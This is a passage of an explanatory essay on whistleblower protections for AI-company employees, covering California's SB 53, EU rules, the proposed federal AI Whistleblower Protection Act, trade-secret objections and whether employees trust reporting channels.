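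SB 53 would not protect Nadia. Her job probably does not make her a covered employee, and wrong information about voting is not a catastrophic risk as the law defines it. An older California law protects employees more generally, but only when they report lawbreaking, as Bullock and Arnold explain. Nadia has no reason to think her company has broken a law.

### The EU's rules and reporting tool

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of many EU laws, and Article 87 of the AI Act extends it to breaches of that act. According to the Longterm Wiki, this explicit protection began in August 2026. The EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models, had opened an anonymous reporting tool in November 2025. For about nine months, people who used the tool could be sure of protection only if what they reported also broke another law that the directive covered.

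The directive protects more people than SB 53 does. According to the EU appendix to OpenAI's policy, it also covers former employees, job applicants, contractors, shareholders and people who help someone make a report. The directive can also protect someone who goes to the press, for instance if the authorities failed to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent.

If Nadia worked in Dublin, she would still need reasonable grounds to believe that the information she reported was true and concerned an actual or potential breach. A suspicion that a chatbot might be biased is probably not enough. She would have a better case if the AI Act required her company to assess this risk, because not testing for it could itself be a breach.

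### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The United States has no federal law specifically for AI whistleblowers. Three Republican and three Democratic senators, including Charles Grassley, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* on 15 May 2025. It would protect employees who tell the government or their own company about a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. It would also protect employees who report security weaknesses that could let outsiders steal a company's AI models.

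Bullock and Arnold support the bill partly because the law lags behind technology. When the file-sharing service Napster started in 1999, nobody could be sure whether it was illegal, and the courts were still dealing with similar services in 2005. An employee at an AI company might likewise see a danger years before a court or legislature decides it is unlawful.

According to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, the bill would let employees who suffered retaliation get their jobs back and receive double their lost pay. No contract could waive these rights, so a company could not use a non-disparagement agreement to prevent a protected report.

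The bill has support but has made little progress. Twenty-two groups wrote to the chairman of the Senate committee responsible for it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In summer 2026, PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* still listed it as in committee. It will lapse on 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends, unless both houses pass it first.

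Even if the bill became law, Nadia would have to describe a specific danger, but she could say only that the chatbot might be misleading some voters and that nobody had checked.

### The objection about trade secrets

The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that the protections could expose trade secrets. Anthropic later supported SB 53. The concern about trade secrets has some force, because a report about a dangerous model may have to describe how the model works. A competitor could save months of research by reading it, and a foreign government might use it too. In a statement accompanying its policy, OpenAI (2026) wrote that employees may raise concerns but may reveal trade secrets only in disclosures that the law protects.

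Bullock and Arnold reply that a law can limit who receives the information. The federal bill protects reports within the company and to appropriate officials, but not to journalists or campaign groups. This matters because a regulator can keep details confidential that a newspaper would publish. The objection is therefore a good reason to restrict where employees may send confidential details, but not a good one for letting companies punish them for going to the government.

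Under the restriction, some reports may not be followed up, because officials may lack the time or expertise. It also excludes private evaluators such as METR. Nadia can make her proposal without revealing any secret, so the objection is no reason for her company to leave her unprotected.

### Tests that nobody proposes

Most of these rules apply once an employee has something to report, such as a danger or a breach of the law. A fault found in testing often qualifies. Before Nadia tests the chatbot, she has only an idea that it may be faulty. If she tests it on 1,000 questions about voting and it gives supporters of one party the wrong deadline 80 times, she has evidence she can show to Compliance or a regulator.

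If an employee never mentions her idea for a safety test, nobody retaliates against her and investigators have nothing to examine. A stronger rule against retaliation might encourage her to speak, but only if it clearly covered proposals for tests. OpenAI's reference to gaps in red-teaming comes closest to covering them. A company could go further by promising in writing that no one will suffer for proposing a test, whatever its subject or result. It could also add the test to a list of required tests.

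### Dismissal for another stated reason

Most American employees work "at will", meaning that an employer can dismiss them for any reason the law does not forbid, so a company that wants to remove a critic can give a different reason. OpenAI's definition of retaliation excludes "honest feedback or performance management". Some exclusion like this is necessary, because otherwise an incompetent employee could protect herself by filing a report. But it also lets a manager who resents an employee's proposal give her a poor rating for "setting the wrong priorities", and she would have to show that this was not an honest assessment.

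The strongest evidence of retaliation would usually be inside the company, in managers' messages and in records of how the company treated other employees with similar faults. AIWI points out that OpenAI's policy does not rule out using attorney-client privilege to keep discussions of a report confidential, so an employee may be unable to see what managers and lawyers said about her.

Two cases from the Future of Life Institute's index show how hard it can be to tell whether an employee lost a job in retaliation. A senior sales employee at Google in Britain reported a manager, whom the company later dismissed for gross misconduct. Google then made her redundant. She said this was retaliation, Google said it was a normal restructuring, and an employment judge rejected all her claims. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed an executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT, and gave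 sexual discrimination as the reason. The stated reason may have been the true one in both cases, but colleagues who know only the order of events cannot tell whether it was.

Some laws place more of the burden of proof on the employer. In California, once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the company must provide clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Under the EU directive, an employee has to show only that she made a protected report and then suffered harm, and the employer must prove that it had another justification. These rules considerably help someone who has reported a breach, but Nadia could rely on them only if her proposal counted as a protected report.

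Even a good legal claim may not be enough to persuade a frightened employee to speak. The tester in the earlier example expected a benefit of 1 point from speaking up and saw a 5% chance of losing 50 points. Even if a successful lawsuit would fully compensate her, she would speak up only if she thought her chance of winning was above 60%. At 60%, her expected loss is 0.05 × 50 × (1 − 0.6) = 1 point, which equals the expected benefit. This calculation leaves out the time and strain of suing a former employer.

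### Whether employees use and trust the channels

Little is known about how often employees of AI companies use these channels. No leading AI company regularly publishes how many reports it receives, what it does about them, or how many of the people who made them later left. By contrast, a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, cited by AIWI, found that 54% published statistics on whistleblowing. Anthropic has promised to monitor how well its policy works and has informally shared some information about its use, but AIWI was still asking for regular reports in December 2025.

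AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors of leading AI companies and found that many did not know about or understand their company's reporting system. Some distrusted it, suspecting that a report would achieve nothing or would be a trap. One expected "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. Another felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedure, and a former employee said that managers automatically learned who had taken whistleblowing training. AIWI campaigns for better protection and does not give the number of interviews, so these remarks cannot show how common distrust is.

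One company responded to AIWI's campaign for published policies with a cease-and-desist letter, according to Transformer. Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, declined to name the company. Employees who heard about the letter would have had reason to doubt that the company welcomed questions about its reporting system.

Most whistleblowers seem to try their employer first. In 2021, about 75% of the people who received awards from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, had first reported internally. AIWI also cites a figure that 95% of documented retaliation cases involved people who had reported internally first. If the two groups were comparable, people who started internally would have been about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as those who did not (0.95 ÷ 0.75, divided by 0.05 ÷ 0.25). They are not fully comparable, since the first figure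 covers only whistleblowers who received awards. But it is plausible that reporting internally first raises the risk of retaliation, because a company cannot easily punish someone whose report it does not know about.

The law can also favour reporting outside the company. The Supreme Court has ruled that the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial law, protects whistleblowers from retaliation only if they have reported to the SEC. AIWI therefore advises AI employees to see an independent lawyer before they raise a serious concern internally. This advice is sensible for someone who has found a grave danger, but hardly anyone who only wants to suggest a safety test will hire a lawyer first.

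Internal channels can still benefit a company. A 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 American companies, also cited by AIWI, found that companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. Like Edmondson's hospital study, it suggests that a high number of reports can be a good sign. It does not prove that the reports prevented the fines and lawsuits, since well-run companies may both encourage reports and break fewer laws.

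The most useful statistics on testing gaps would be how many reports concerned a missing test and how many of those led the company to run it. OpenAI already accepts such reports, so it could publish both numbers without naming anyone or revealing how its models work.
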